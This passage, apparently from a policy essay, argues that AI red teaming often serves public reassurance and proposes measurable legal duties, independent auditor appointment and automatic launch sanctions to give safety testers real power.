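This is a strong argument against treating a red team's report as a guarantee. Red teaming may still protect people, because a company that finds and fixes forty faults has probably made its model safer even if others remain. Spelda and Stritecky themselves mention evidence that filters can make a model harder to misuse.

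The argument explains more convincingly why red teams stay peripheral. If a company mainly needs to reassure the public, it gets most of the benefit by having a red team and publishing its work. Giving the team the power to delay a launch adds cost but little reassurance. A law that requires only a statement that red teaming took place would not give the company more reason to grant that power.

### Duties that are harder to fake

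A legal duty is harder to meet symbolically when it sets a requirement that an outsider can measure. For example, an auditor can check computer records to see whether testers had 20 days and the computing power they asked for. A fixed figure also prevents a firm that is content to be "the second least" compliant from excusing itself by pointing to a worse rival. Exact rules can become outdated, as OpenAI's older prompt-injection tests did. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by specifying the testers' time, resources and powers and leaving the choice of tests to people who know the model.

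Given the problem Edelman identified with visible offices, auditors need evidence of what a safety office has done. For each release, an auditor could compare what the safety staff recommended, what the executives decided and what reason they gave. Illinois's requirement to assess empowerment gives auditors grounds to request these records. If the staff never recommended anything inconvenient, the auditor could interview them without their managers to ask why.

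Illinois forbids the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. But the company still picks the auditor and can pick another one next year, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. A regulator that assigned auditors, or fixed their appointments for several years, would remove much of this pressure. The same reform would help evaluators who now depend on a developer's goodwill.

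Finally, the sanction has to cost more than compliance. The EU's power to recall a model is more serious than Illinois's fines, because a recalled model earns nothing. But a regulator would probably hesitate to use that power over a missed week of testing. A smaller automatic sanction may help testers more. For example, if a model couldn't go on sale until its testing report was complete, the launch manager would need that report from the head of evaluations.
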